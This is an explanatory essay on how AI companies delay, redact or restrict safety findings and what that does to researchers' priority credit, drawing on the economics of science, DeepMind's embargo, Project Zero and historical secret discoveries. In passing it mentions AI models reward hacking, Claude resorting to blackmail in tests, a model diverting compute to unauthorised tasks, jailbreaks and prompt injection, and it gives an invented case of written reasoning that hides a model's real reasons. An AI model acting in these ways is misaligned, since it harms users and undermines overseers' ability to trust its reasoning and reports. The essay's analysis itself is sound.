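# Delayed, redacted and restricted disclosure of AI safety findings, and whether it can replace open scientific credit

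## What open publication does for a safety researcher, and why some findings are held back

AI safety research studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of it happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff test whether a model will help someone make a weapon, whether it behaves differently during testing than in ordinary use, and whether the reasoning it writes before an answer accurately describes how it reached that answer. The developers publish some results in papers that anyone can read, and withhold others because publication would help a competitor, help someone do harm, or make the company look bad.

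A company that doesn't publish a safety finding in full and right away can still publish it late, publish it with parts removed, or show it to a chosen few, such as an outside evaluator, a government institute or a rival company. All three options extend at least some of the safety benefit beyond the company, but they differ a lot in what the researchers who did the work get from them. Scientists ordinarily earn their reputations by publishing first and openly, so a safety researcher who can't do that has less to show future employers.

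Priority is the status of being the first to make a finding. Open priority-based credit is recognition for being the first to publish a result that anyone can read, check and cite. Scooping is when someone else publishes the same finding before you do.

### How science pays for a discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of scientific reward in 1957. As *The reward system of science* summarises it, Merton thought the purpose of science as an institution was to extend certified knowledge, and he described four norms that serve this purpose. Universalism means judging a claim without regard to who makes it. Communism, in his sense, means that findings belong to the whole community. Disinterestedness means putting the common aim above private gain, and organised scepticism means testing claims before accepting them. Scientists who live up to these norms are rewarded with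 recognition, which includes symbolic goods such as citations and prizes as well as material ones such as posts and grants.

A scientist who publishes gives up every claim to the finding except credit for discovering it, and can establish that credit only by making the finding public.

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained why such a bargain might make sense. *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (Dasgupta and David, 1985) compares scientists, who add to a stock of knowledge open to all, with technologists, who care about the income that private parties can earn from a discovery. They developed the idea in a longer paper in 1994, and Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) restated it in easy-to-follow steps in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*.

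When someone has written knowledge down clearly enough to pass on, any number of people can use it at once, and discovering it again adds nothing. It is also hard to sell, because a buyer wants to know what the information is before paying for it, and a buyer who knows it no longer needs to pay. Kenneth Arrow made this point in 1962, and he thought the difficulty was worst for fundamental research, which may turn out to be useful in fields the seller has never heard of. A market left to itself will therefore pay discoverers too little.

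Society can address this problem in more than one way. One is to reward the first discoverer with reputation, on condition that the discoverer tells everyone. Barba Navaretti and colleagues call this arrangement Science. Another, which they call Technology, is to let the discoverer profit by keeping others from using the knowledge, through patents, copyright or secrecy. Whether an experiment counts as Science or Technology in this sense depends on who pays for it and on what terms, not on its subject or method.

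A safety researcher at a frontier developer may have trained in a university and may run experiments that any university would publish, while working for an organisation whose business depends on keeping some knowledge secret. More money for safety teams would not obviously fix this. In a paper for a 2010 economics conference, Gans and Murray set out what they call the "openness gap" argument, which holds that even where private money would pay for an important project, only public funding and the institutions around it produce the best level of disclosure.

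The open system also involves some secrecy. Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a New Economics of Science*, judged that reward by reputation works fairly well overall, but that the pursuit of priority causes many specific inefficiencies. One is that a race in which the winner takes nearly everything can encourage secrecy, as Scientific American noted in an article on the priority rule. Researchers keep quiet until they are ready to publish. Any partial route should therefore be compared with academic science as people practise it, including the months of silence before a paper comes out.

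An open paper does five things at once for the people who write it and the people who read it:

1. It fixes a date. Anyone can see that the finding existed by that day, which helps to settle a later dispute over who was first.
2. It names the authors. The credit goes to particular people, and not only to the company that employs them.
3. It lets others check the result. They can read the method, repeat the experiment and report that it failed.
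4. It reaches those who can use it, including people whom the authors would never have thought to tell.
5. It leaves a record that a future employer can read without asking the present employer's permission.

A paper provides a date, named authors, a record, outside checking and reach all at once, but these can be separated. For example, a dated private document establishes a date but reaches nobody, while a company blog post with no names on it can reach everyone without helping the researcher's next job application. The date, the names and the record mostly serve the researcher, while checking and reach mostly serve everyone else. But checking also affects the researcher's credit, because a claim that nobody outside the company could test is worth less as a credential when readers have to take the company's word for it.

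A public record matters more than it may seem, because a reputation earned inside a company doesn't carry over well to other places. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that the company had historically promoted leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out. That may be a good way to reward people, but he also wrote that he could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on, so an outsider would have had trouble judging what a promotion there reflected. Freedom to publish can also affect whether researchers stay. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Miles Brundage listed it among his reasons, along with independence and a wish to work on issues that cut across the industry.

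### Why a company holds a finding back

The most obvious reason to hold back a finding is that it is commercially sensitive, meaning that publishing it would help competitors or hurt the company's business. Suppose a team works out how to stop reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. A coding model that does this is both a safety concern and a bad product, so a company that knows the fix can sell a better model. Publishing the fix would let competitors use it too.

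The self-driving-car industry offers some support for taking this motive seriously. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a study from the same year in which Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people at self-driving-car companies. Interviewees treated safety knowledge as a private asset that gave their firms an edge. Some also worried that shared crash data would reveal how a firm built its machine-learning models. One interviewee pointed to the duplicated effort that resulted, with many companies driving around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data.

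Findings are also held back when they are hazardous, meaning that publishing them would help someone cause serious harm. The standard example is a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. If a red team (people whose job is to attack the model before others do) finds a jailbreak that works on a capable model already on sale, a full write-up would give readers instructions for using it. *On closed-door AI safety research* treats this as a legitimate reason to withhold a finding, and few people in the field would disagree.

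A finding can be both commercially sensitive and hazardous. For example, a result in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, might show how to make the model more efficient. Publishing it could help competitors catch up. It could also improve everyone's models, including those of careless developers, which is hazardous if faster progress is itself a danger. The post makes both points and adds that a company may withhold such a result for its own use rather than for altruistic reasons. Similarly, a detailed description of a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons could help attackers find its holes and help rivals build their own.

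This overlap causes problems later because the two reasons call for different treatment, and outsiders usually can't tell which one is behind a decision to withhold. Commercial sensitivity tends to fade as competitors catch up, while a hazard may end as soon as a company fixes the vulnerability or may last for decades. A company that cites hazard may be right about it and also welcome the commercial protection.

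Companies may also hold back findings to avoid embarrassment or, in the extreme case, legal exposure. A company may have found a safety technique that works but is too expensive to use, and publishing it would lead people to ask why its own products lack it. Or it may have found a problem and no solution. Neither case involves a trade secret or a danger to the public. Publishing bad news can bring hostile press coverage. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post recalled such coverage after Anthropic reported that its model Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, and thought it sad that the company had suffered for being open. Another reader thought the criticism fair, because he had understood Anthropic to be presenting some of the conduct as a feature. Anthropic's own report had called the behaviour "concerning", so at least part of the bad press seems to have come from misreading.

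The post uses General Motors to illustrate the legal risk. According to a memorandum from a 2014 hearing, the company knew that a weak ignition switch could shut off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving, ten years before it recalled about 2.5 million cars. General Motors paid $625 million in compensation on 399 claims, 124 of them for deaths, and in 2015 forfeited another $900 million under an agreement with the US Department of Justice. An internal document showing that a company knew of a danger can become evidence against it, which gives lawyers a reason to keep findings quiet or unwritten. But General Motors' position was so bad because it had known about the danger for a decade while drivers were unaware of it.

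Hazard is the only one of these reasons that gives the public an interest in holding findings back, and people disagree about how far that interest extends, as the later arguments over closed research show.

### What insiders report

French-Owen, who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, has given the most direct public account of the company's unpublished safety work. He said that more people worked on safety than an outsider might guess, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, help with bioweapons and prompt injection (text planted in a web page or document that hijacks a model reading it). He also said that most of this work "isn't published" and that OpenAI should do more to get it out.

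He is a fairly good witness for the claim because he had no obvious motive to criticize the company. He had no quarrel with it, spoke warmly of his colleagues and praised its motives. But his main project was Codex, a coding product, and he described his view as a "little window" into a big place. He gave no figures and no reason why the work stayed inside the company. He called OpenAI very secretive, but he attributed that to intense outside scrutiny and press leaks and didn't connect it to safety papers.

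*On closed-door AI safety research*, written by a then-participant in the research training programme MATS, takes French-Owen's remark as one of its starting points. It uses the term "safety hoarding" for delaying publication of important safety research for commercial gain, and describes several possible incentives. Corporate customers pay for reliability, so a company could profit from being the only safe supplier. If regulation tightens, a company that already knows how to comply gains a lead over those that don't. And if the public comes to care more about safety, a result held back until then will earn more praise than it would now.

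All of this is plausible, and the post claims little more than that. It opens by expressing confidence that frontier developers keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why. It also says that ordinary reasons probably explain most of the unpublished work. Writing a good paper takes a lot of effort. Teams are busy getting the next model out, and their employers value using a technique more than telling others about it. Much useful safety work is engineering that slightly improves a published method, and the people who do it may not think it worth a paper, even if a hundred such improvements would matter together.

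The post gathers mixed testimony. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company publishes most of its work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, but later acknowledged that he might be unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met pushback on several projects. A former policy researcher described a growing number of hurdles before approval, and said it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. A former member of the technical staff said that OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. Former Google DeepMind researchers described more caution about helping competitors, and the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had put a waiting period on some papers. Two Anthropic researchers, asked about two years apart, gave nearly the same answer: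 staff are largely free to publish, but some work doesn't come out, and the time publishing takes is a real drawback.

Gao and French-Owen may both be right, although their accounts seem to conflict. They would be if most safety work at OpenAI concerns practical risks and goes unpublished, while most of a much smaller body of work on existential risk is published. The unpublished work would then be mostly on filters, abuse detection and similar topics, where the mundane explanations for not publishing also fit best.

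An objection in the comments under the post seems to me*—*

though not entirely to the post's writer*—*the most serious one. A corporate customer will pay for a model that doesn't misbehave in the customer's own business. The same customer has little reason to pay for a slightly lower chance of global catastrophe, because everyone bears that risk whichever supplier the customer picks. If so, the commercial motive for hoarding is weakest for the findings that bear only on catastrophe. The writer replied that the two kinds of safety are hard to separate. A model that diverts computing power to tasks nobody authorised is a warning sign of something worse, and it also runs up the customer's bill. The commenter accepted the example. What remains of the objection is that hoarding should be concentrated where safety and product quality overlap, and a lot of current work falls there.

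This evidence consists of one memoir, a handful of conversations (several of them anonymous) and a newspaper report, none of which counts how often companies publish or withhold safety research. All of it dates from 2025 or earlier, and company policies change. The post proposes a study of how often companies publish safety papers compared with other papers over time, but that would cover only published work. Measuring the share withheld would require access to the companies' internal research, and the post suggests doing this through outside audits under confidentiality agreements.

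Some unpublished findings still spread. The former member of OpenAI's technical staff who spoke about the Superalignment team said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which may help companies near each other. Such gossip reaches a few people who can use the finding, but it leaves no reliable record of the date or authors.

### Limiting disclosure by time, content and audience

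A company that wants to disclose something, but not everything to everyone at once, can limit the time, the content or the audience.

Under delayed publication, also called an embargo, the full paper comes out after a fixed period or once a condition is met, such as a model being released or a weakness being fixed.

A company can limit the content of a write-up by redacting or sanitizing it. In a redacted write-up, the company removes passages from a public document and marks each removal, so readers know roughly where something is missing. In a sanitized write-up, the company rewrites the document to leave out the sensitive content without marking the omissions. Marked removals let readers ask whether a redaction is material, meaning that the removed content would change or support their judgement of the main claim. Readers of a sanitized write-up don't know that there is anything to ask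 about.

A company can limit the audience for a finding through restricted circulation, disclosing it only to chosen people who may not pass it on. A cross-lab briefing is a direct, non-public account that one AI company gives another. An external reviewer is an outside body that sees the non-public evidence and publishes a judgement on it. Companies can combine limits on audience, content and timing, for instance by briefing a government institute now and publishing a redacted paper in a year.

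An invented example will make it possible to compare the routes on the same finding. No real company or result stands behind it.

A team at a frontier developer studies a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The company relies on that reasoning to catch bad behaviour, so the team wants to know how often it reflects the model's real reasons. The team plants hints in test questions, collects 100 cases in which the hint demonstrably changed the answer, and checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. It does in 70 of the 100 cases before a certain training step, but in only 40 after it. When the team repeats the test without that step, the drop disappears. The team also finds a change to the step that reverses most of the drop.

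Other developers would want to know this, since they may be using a similar step and trusting written reasoning that has become less trustworthy. But they couldn't understand the remedy without a description of the step, which is part of the company's training recipe and which competitors would want. The bare figures, 70 and 40, reveal very little of the recipe, but they are awkward for the company because it has already sold a model trained with the step and told customers that it monitors the model's reasoning. Publication may also be somewhat hazardous, because it would show a developer who wanted a model with less revealing reasoning how to get one.

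So some parts of the finding are more sensitive than others: the size of the drop, the step that causes it, and the remedy. The team has put all three in an internal memo that only colleagues can open, with a date and four names at the top.

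## Delayed publication and proof of who was first

The memo proves little outside the company, because anyone who doubts its date has to trust the company's own files, and its four authors can't show it to a future employer. A delay is the mildest limit the company could set. Readers would still get the figures, the method and the names, so a delayed paper would eventually do everything an open one does. In the meantime, somebody else may publish the same finding, or the company may retire the model the paper is about.

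How much the authors should worry depends on what ends the delay. It may end after a fixed period or when a condition is met. A less welcome possibility is an open-ended delay, which lasts until someone with authority changes their mind.

Authors can plan around a fixed delay, but an open-ended one is hard to tell apart from a refusal. The length of a conditional delay depends on who controls the condition. For example, if the team may publish once the company has retrained its model without the offending step, the company decides when that happens and may be in no hurry.

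### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

The best-known fixed delay in AI research is Google DeepMind's. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI, which produces text and images, and a tougher internal review. The purpose was to stop competitors from benefiting. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

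Some papers were never published. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which summarises the investigation, says these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, and papers that made Gemini look worse than its competitors. DeepMind also blocked some work on weaknesses in other companies' systems, apparently to avoid looking hostile. One such paper concerned OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, a blog summary of the same article.

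DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute. According to the blog summary, the company still published hundreds of papers a year and thought that telling researchers early what they could publish saved them wasted effort. DeepMind also said that before publishing security flaws, it gives the affected company time to fix them. So DeepMind was holding some papers for six months, some until a fix was ready, and some indefinitely. The six-month delay got most of the attention, but it does an author the least harm of the three.

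The researchers' complaints fit that reading. One told the Financial Times that being unable to publish destroys a researcher's career, and ITdaily reports that some people left directly because of the restrictions. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* cites another who couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. (Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and nearly all current language models build on its design.) These worries are about papers that never appear. A researcher who publishes in full after a six-month delay has a much smaller problem, provided nobody else has published the same finding first.

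Those witnesses were all anonymous, but Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, had already complained under his own name. He announced in March 2025 that he was leaving DeepMind after seven years. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He said outsiders might not have noticed, because he had kept publishing by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He thinks research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default. He doesn't mention a six-month wait, so his account supports the report of tougher review more than the report of an embargo. He moved to Anthropic, where people had assured him that the company treats safety work as research and publishes it, though he admitted that he may have received special treatment.

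Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, returned to the subject in August 2026 and reported no loosening of the embargo. She cited figures from Zeki Data, a company that uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. DeepMind hired about twelve of them for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. A quarter of those who left in the previous twelve months went to Anthropic.

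Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, but it also coincided with other possible causes. Current and former staff told Nolan about large cash offers from rivals, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab found themselves building products. The embargo was probably one part of that change, but we can't tell from the figures how many people would have stayed without it.

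### How security researchers limit a delay

People who look for flaws in software have argued about publication delays for decades. Under the traditional compromise, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately and the maker decides when the public finds out. Project Zero, a team at Google, looks for serious flaws in widely used products, many of them made by other companies. Its members worked under the traditional arrangement for more than ten years before giving up on it. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019).

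The team now sets the deadline itself. A maker has 90 days to release a fix. If it meets that deadline, Project Zero gives users 30 days to install the fix before publishing the technical details. Otherwise, Project Zero publishes them on day 90. A maker that promises a fix within the following two weeks can get a short extension, but the details still come out by day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has only seven days to fix it.

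The delay is conditional but has a fixed limit, and that limit seems to be the main reason makers fix flaws in time. Of 2,131 flaws that had gone through the process by July 2025, makers had left only 95 without a fix when Project Zero published. Google had extended the deadline in ten of about 2,100 cases. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, a set of flaws in the design of computer processors. All these figures come from the team that wrote the policy, and there is no comparison group. But the team also reports that one maker became 40% faster over seven years at responding to reports about the same product, which is roughly what we would expect if the deadline worked.

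This process gives the finder reasonably good credit. When a maker releases a fix, it usually publishes an advisory, which normally names the person who reported the flaw. Apple's advisories, for instance, credit members of Project Zero individually. This is a good credential because it comes from a company that did not want to advertise the problem. A few weeks later, the finder can also publish the full technical account.

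In July 2025 Project Zero began publishing a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). The notice gives the maker, the product, the date of the report and the date of the deadline, but no technical details. The aim was to warn companies that build the affected component into their own products, because fixes were often slow to reach them. The notice doesn't name the finders and wasn't meant to give them credit, but it does make the date of the report public and show when to expect the technical details.

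The trial was still running on 3 November 2026. On that day Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 reports waiting for a fix within the deadline and six that had passed it. Five of the six concerned Google's own Pixel phones and Android software, and the oldest had been open for 231 days. Google has let a team of its own employees report these delays publicly, which suggests that a company can commit in advance to a publication rule that will sometimes embarrass it.

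An AI company could copy this by announcing that a team had made a finding about the written reasoning of a named model, and that the full paper would appear by 1 September. Customers who rely on that reasoning would know to ask questions, and the company would find it harder to turn a six-month delay into a permanent one. However, the announcement would reveal more than Project Zero's do, because rival teams that learn a particular kind of experiment on written reasoning gave an interesting result might run it themselves. An attacker gains very little from learning that someone has found a flaw in an image library, since everyone assumes that complicated software has flaws.

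Computer security and AI safety also differ in who decides when a finding is published. Project Zero can publish without the agreement of the product's maker, while a safety researcher at a frontier developer usually needs permission from the same company that benefits from the delay.

### What waiting costs the authors

The risk of being scooped is easy to estimate under a simple assumption. Suppose that rivals reach the same finding and publish it at an average rate of r times a year, and that they are no likelier to do so in one week than in another. Over a very short time dt, the chance that nobody publishes is 1 − r·dt. Multiplying these chances together over a delay of T years gives e^(−rT). The chance that at least one rival publishes first is therefore

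P = 1 − e^(−rT)

| Average rival publications per year (r) | Six-month delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 2 | 63% | 86% | 98% |

A six-month embargo is a serious matter only in a crowded field, and it is hard to know whether a field is crowded.

Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, is one of the few fields where researchers have been able to measure this. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where journals require researchers to deposit their results before publication. The archive records the date of each deposit and keeps the contents hidden until release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein used these records to find 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams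 had independently solved the same structure before either could see the other's work.

They also asked 822 structural biologists how likely a rival was to beat them between submission and publication. The average estimate was 27%, but the true figure was 3%. If that period lasts about four months, 3% corresponds to an r of roughly 0.09, and waiting another six months would add a risk of under 5%. The biologists' estimate corresponds to an r of about 0.9 and a six-month risk of 38%. An embargo may therefore do considerable harm to researchers' morale even where it has little effect on their chance of being first.

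AI safety has no archive of hidden, dated results, so nobody can count its races in the same way. For popular questions, the rate is probably higher than in structural biology, because many experiments need only access to a model that is already on sale, and researchers can post a paper online the day they finish it. Delays at other companies lower the rate, since a competitor that is also withholding its results can't scoop anyone. If every developer waited six months, they would publish in the same order as before. Universities and independent groups would gain the most, because they wouldn't be waiting.

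Hill and Stein found that a scooped team's paper received 21% fewer citations over five years than the winner's and was almost 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The loss was far from total, since the scooped paper still received 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Scooped scientists also earned 20% fewer citations than the winners on the papers they wrote in the following five years, and the gap was 34% for scientists near the start of their careers.

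The expected loss from the embargo is roughly the chance of being scooped multiplied by the size of the loss if that happens. Over six months, the team would expect to lose about 5% of the paper's citations at r = 0.5 and about 13% at r = 2. A junior author would expect to lose about 8% of citations to later work at the lower rate and 21% at the higher one. A senior author, who loses 16% after a scoop, would expect to lose 4% or 10%.

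The losses could be larger for embargoed papers. All the losing teams in the main analysis had finished their work, and most were already dealing with a journal. Teams scooped early in that process lost more than those scooped late, and top journals rarely if ever accepted a paper scooped before submission. Authors under an embargo haven't submitted anything. About three-quarters of the citation penalty came from ending up in a lesser journal, so submitting late matters a lot for citations too.

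There are also reasons to think the penalty might be smaller in AI. Journals count for less there, and many people read papers before any journal or conference has accepted them. Two teams that test different AI models usually don't get results as similar as those of two teams that work out the shape of the same protein. Reputation also partly protects staff at famous companies. When a little-known laboratory scooped a prominent one, the prominent one still received 54% of the pair's citations.

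In the running example, the risk of losing credit varies across parts of the finding. If the company shows customers the model's written reasoning, a university group could plant hints and find that the model mentions them only 40 times in 100. It couldn't measure the earlier figure of 70 without the version of the model from before the training step, and it would have little chance of identifying the step. Only another developer that trains its models in a similar way could do that. So during a six-month embargo, the team is much more likely to lose credit for noticing the problem than for explaining it. That is a decent outcome scientifically, but the first paper to report a problem often attracts the most attention.

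A team can still improve its paper after a rival publishes first. Hill and Stein looked separately at teams that learned of a rival's paper after running their experiments but before depositing a result. Those teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that had already deposited when a rival beat them, and used the time to solve additional structures and say more about what the protein does. Authors under an embargo could likewise test more models or study the remedy in more detail, if their employer gives them the time.

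Even without a rival, the paper may lose its value during the delay. Suppose the company sells the model for nine months before replacing it. A six-month delay that begins on the day of release leaves customers three months to act on the warning. If the replacement uses the same training step, the paper still matters, but readers will reasonably ask whether the numbers still hold, and the authors may have to rerun everything. If the replacement doesn't use it, the paper is mainly of historical interest. The 70 and the 40 will go out of date soonest. The explanation of why the step reduced honest reporting should stay useful longer, because other developers may discover the same step later.

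Delay can also improve research. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein model a scientist who can improve a project by working on it longer but risks a rival publishing first. The model predicts that the most promising projects attract the most competitors, who then rush. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science* (2025) explains that structural biologists working on the most contested proteins deposited their results two months sooner than others did, and that those results were of lower quality. If a team had proof of priority that other people would respect, it could use an embargo to repeat its experiment without risking its claim to be first.

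### Proving a date without revealing the finding

Scientific journals have long printed the date they received a manuscript alongside the date of publication, so even a paper that spent a year in review can show when its authors had the result. This date is more believable than one in a company's files because the journal has no stake in who was first. But editors and reviewers have to read the manuscript, and a company with a trade secret may not want them to.

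A sealed deposit avoids this. The author gives a closed envelope to a trusted institution, which records the date and stores the envelope. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed envelopes since the eighteenth century. Nobody at the academy needs to know what is inside, so the academy vouches only for the date.

Scientists without a trusted institution sometimes published their claims as anagrams. In 1610 Galileo thought he had seen that Saturn was three bodies, and he sent out an anagram of a Latin sentence saying so. Kepler tried to solve it and got a sentence about Mars having two moons. The same letters fitted both claims, so the method was poor proof of what Galileo had seen.

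A cryptographic hash does the same job much better. A hash function is a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. With the widely used function SHA-256, the string has 64 characters, and changing one letter of the file changes it completely. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to make two different files that give the same string. The team in the running example could use it like this:

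1. They put the memo, the data, the code and their four names in one file, and add a long random string.
2. They run the file through SHA-256 and get 64 characters.
3. They publish those characters somewhere they can't backdate, such as a printed newspaper or a public time-stamping service.
4. When the embargo ends, they release the file, including the random string.
5. Anyone can run the same function on the file. If the 64 characters match, the team had exactly that file on the earlier date.

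The random string is needed because a rival could otherwise guess the file's contents and check each guess against the hash. Suppose the file held only one sentence, giving the number of cases out of 100 before and after the training step. Each number has 101 possible values, so there are 10,201 possible pairs. A rival who guessed the wording could hash all of them in well under a second and see which one matched. With the random string included, there are far too many possible files to try.

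The procedure costs almost nothing and gives very strong proof of possession. It doesn't prove that the finding is true, because the hash would match even if the file contained a mistake or invented data. Readers can't start checking the finding until the file is released, and by then the company may have withdrawn the model. Unless the company keeps a copy and lets outsiders test it, the result could be impossible to repeat.

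An author could also commit to many guesses and reveal only the one that came true. With 20 independent guesses, each with a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. The defence is to have every author list all their commitments in one public register, so readers can see how many the author never opened. Including the data in each commitment also helps, because inventing 20 believable sets of experimental records takes more effort than writing 20 sentences.

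The hardest limit for an employee is legal, because the company owns the memo, the data and perhaps even the random string. A researcher who leaves may be able to point to the 64-character hash in an old newspaper but have no right to publish the file it was computed from. Before relying on a hash, a team would want a written promise that the company will publish the file by a certain date or let the authors do so.

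A proven date only helps if other researchers care about it. *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017) reports that physicists accept the date stamp on a paper posted to the preprint server arXiv as a claim to priority, without waiting for a journal. Some biologists fear that posting there will get them scooped, but the paper says this can't happen because the date establishes their priority. But a preprint earns its author credit while also making the result public.

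Hidden, dated deposits in the Protein Data Bank did not spare teams the penalty for coming out second. In each of Hill and Stein's races, both teams had deposited their work with this neutral archive before seeing the other's, and the archive could prove it. In one race, a team in Leiden collected its data in February 2012, seven months before its rivals in Irvine, California. But the Irvine team deposited its structure one week earlier than the Leiden team and released it two months earlier. The Irvine team published in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden team published in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

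Scientists have a reason to ignore hidden dates, even if doing so is partly unfair. Full credit for an unopened hash would break the bargain that Dasgupta and David described, because it would reward the discoverer for having the result when someone else published it. It would also let a company gain priority for years of findings that nobody else could use.

A compromise would be to share the credit if the team opens its commitment within a short period. Some journals already go partway towards this by offering a grace period in which they will still consider a scooped paper. Hill and Stein mention *PLoS Biology* as an example. A grace period at least as long as the embargo would cover any rival paper that appeared while the authors were waiting.

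### Plutonium, a sealed envelope and public-key cryptography

Some longer delays in the past have well-recorded dates. On 28 January 1941 the journal *Physical Review* received a letter from Glenn Seaborg, Edwin McMillan, Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl reporting evidence for element 94, which they later called plutonium. A second letter, with stronger chemical evidence, arrived on 7 March. The authors agreed to hold both back because the element might be useful in a bomb. The journal printed them in April 1946 with the original receipt dates and a note explaining the delay.

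Five years of silence did the discoverers' standing little harm. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on elements heavier than uranium. They had a date from an independent journal, but they also had unusual luck in their competitors. Anyone else able to make plutonium during the war was likely to be working in secret too, so the rate at which rivals published was close to zero. And by the time the letters came out, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki had made the importance of plutonium obvious. (Recognition inside the wartime laboratories is a separate matter, which belongs with the later discussion of weapons research.)

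Wolfgang Doeblin, a young German-born mathematician serving in the French army, sent the Academy of Sciences a sealed envelope in February 1940. It contained work on random motion, titled "On Kolmogorov's equation". The deposit was equally good proof of the date, but he shot himself that June, when German troops were about to capture him. The academy would normally have kept the envelope shut for a hundred years, but it opened it in May 2000 with his family's agreement.

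The manuscript contained a version of a central result in the mathematics of random processes, which Kiyosi Itô had developed independently in Japan during the 1940s and which had long been taught as Itô's formula. Doeblin's priority on the points he had covered was easy to establish, because the academy had recorded the date and mathematicians could check a sixty-year-old proof as easily as a new one. Some textbooks now call the result the Itô–Doeblin formula, but most people still use Itô's name alone. That seems fair, because other mathematicians had been able to read and build on Itô's papers, while Doeblin's work could not influence the subject from inside an envelope.

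Three researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, lived to see others become famous for discoveries they had made first. In the usual kind of encryption, two people must share a secret key before they can exchange secret messages. James Ellis showed in an internal report of January 1970 that this wasn't necessary in principle. Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found another method, which let two people agree on a key in public.

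Outside the agency, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method much like Williamson's in November 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977 and published it in a journal the next year. The method became known as RSA, after their initials, and later protected a great deal of internet traffic. The British mathematicians said nothing in public because their work belonged to the government.

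GCHQ acknowledged the work of Ellis, Cocks and Williamson in December 1997. The only evidence of when they had done it was the agency's own documents, with no outside archive or sealed envelope, but people in the field generally accepted the dates. In 2010 the engineering society IEEE honoured the three men for inventing public-key cryptography. But the methods are still named after the researchers who first published them, and those researchers received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman won it in 2002, and Diffie and Hellman in 2015.

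Ellis made his discovery in secret almost seven years before others made it publicly, and Cocks made his about three and a half years before. A company that held either finding for only six months would still have published well before its rivals. Ellis wrote an account of the discovery in 1987, but GCHQ kept it secret for another ten years. He died on 25 November 1997, a few weeks before the agency released it.

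## Redacted and sanitized write-ups

GCHQ could have cut any passages of Ellis's account that still needed protecting and released the rest, instead of keeping it all secret until 1997. An AI company with a sensitive finding has the same option. Publishing a partial account straight away gives the authors a public date and a paper with their names on it, so they avoid most of the risks of waiting. But readers have to judge the claim without all the evidence for it, and may believe the authors less as a result.

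### Marked removals and silent omissions

The marks in a redacted write-up matter most for the parts of the document that the company left alone.

Suppose a risk report contains nothing about whether the model deliberately does badly in tests. If the company marks every removal and there is no mark, readers can conclude that the draft didn't cover the subject either. If the company also makes silent cuts, readers can't tell whether it never ran such a test or ran one and cut an alarming result. If they learn of even one silent cut, they therefore have reason to doubt the whole document.

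In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that hiding information often doesn't help you if everyone knows you have it and could prove it. Suppose a company is known to have measured how often its model's written reasoning mentions a planted hint, but it blacks out the result. Readers assume the score is below 90 out of 100, because a company with a 90 would have published it. A company with a 70 then does better by publishing than by being grouped with those that scored less. The same logic applies at 60 and at 50, until only companies with very low scores have a reason to hide them.

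Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that this fails when readers don't know whether the information exists. A company with a bad score can then pass for one that never ran the test. Readers of a sanitized write-up are in roughly the same position, because they can't tell whether anything was removed. Marking a removal shows them that something was, so a company with a respectable reason for it has a strong incentive to state that reason.

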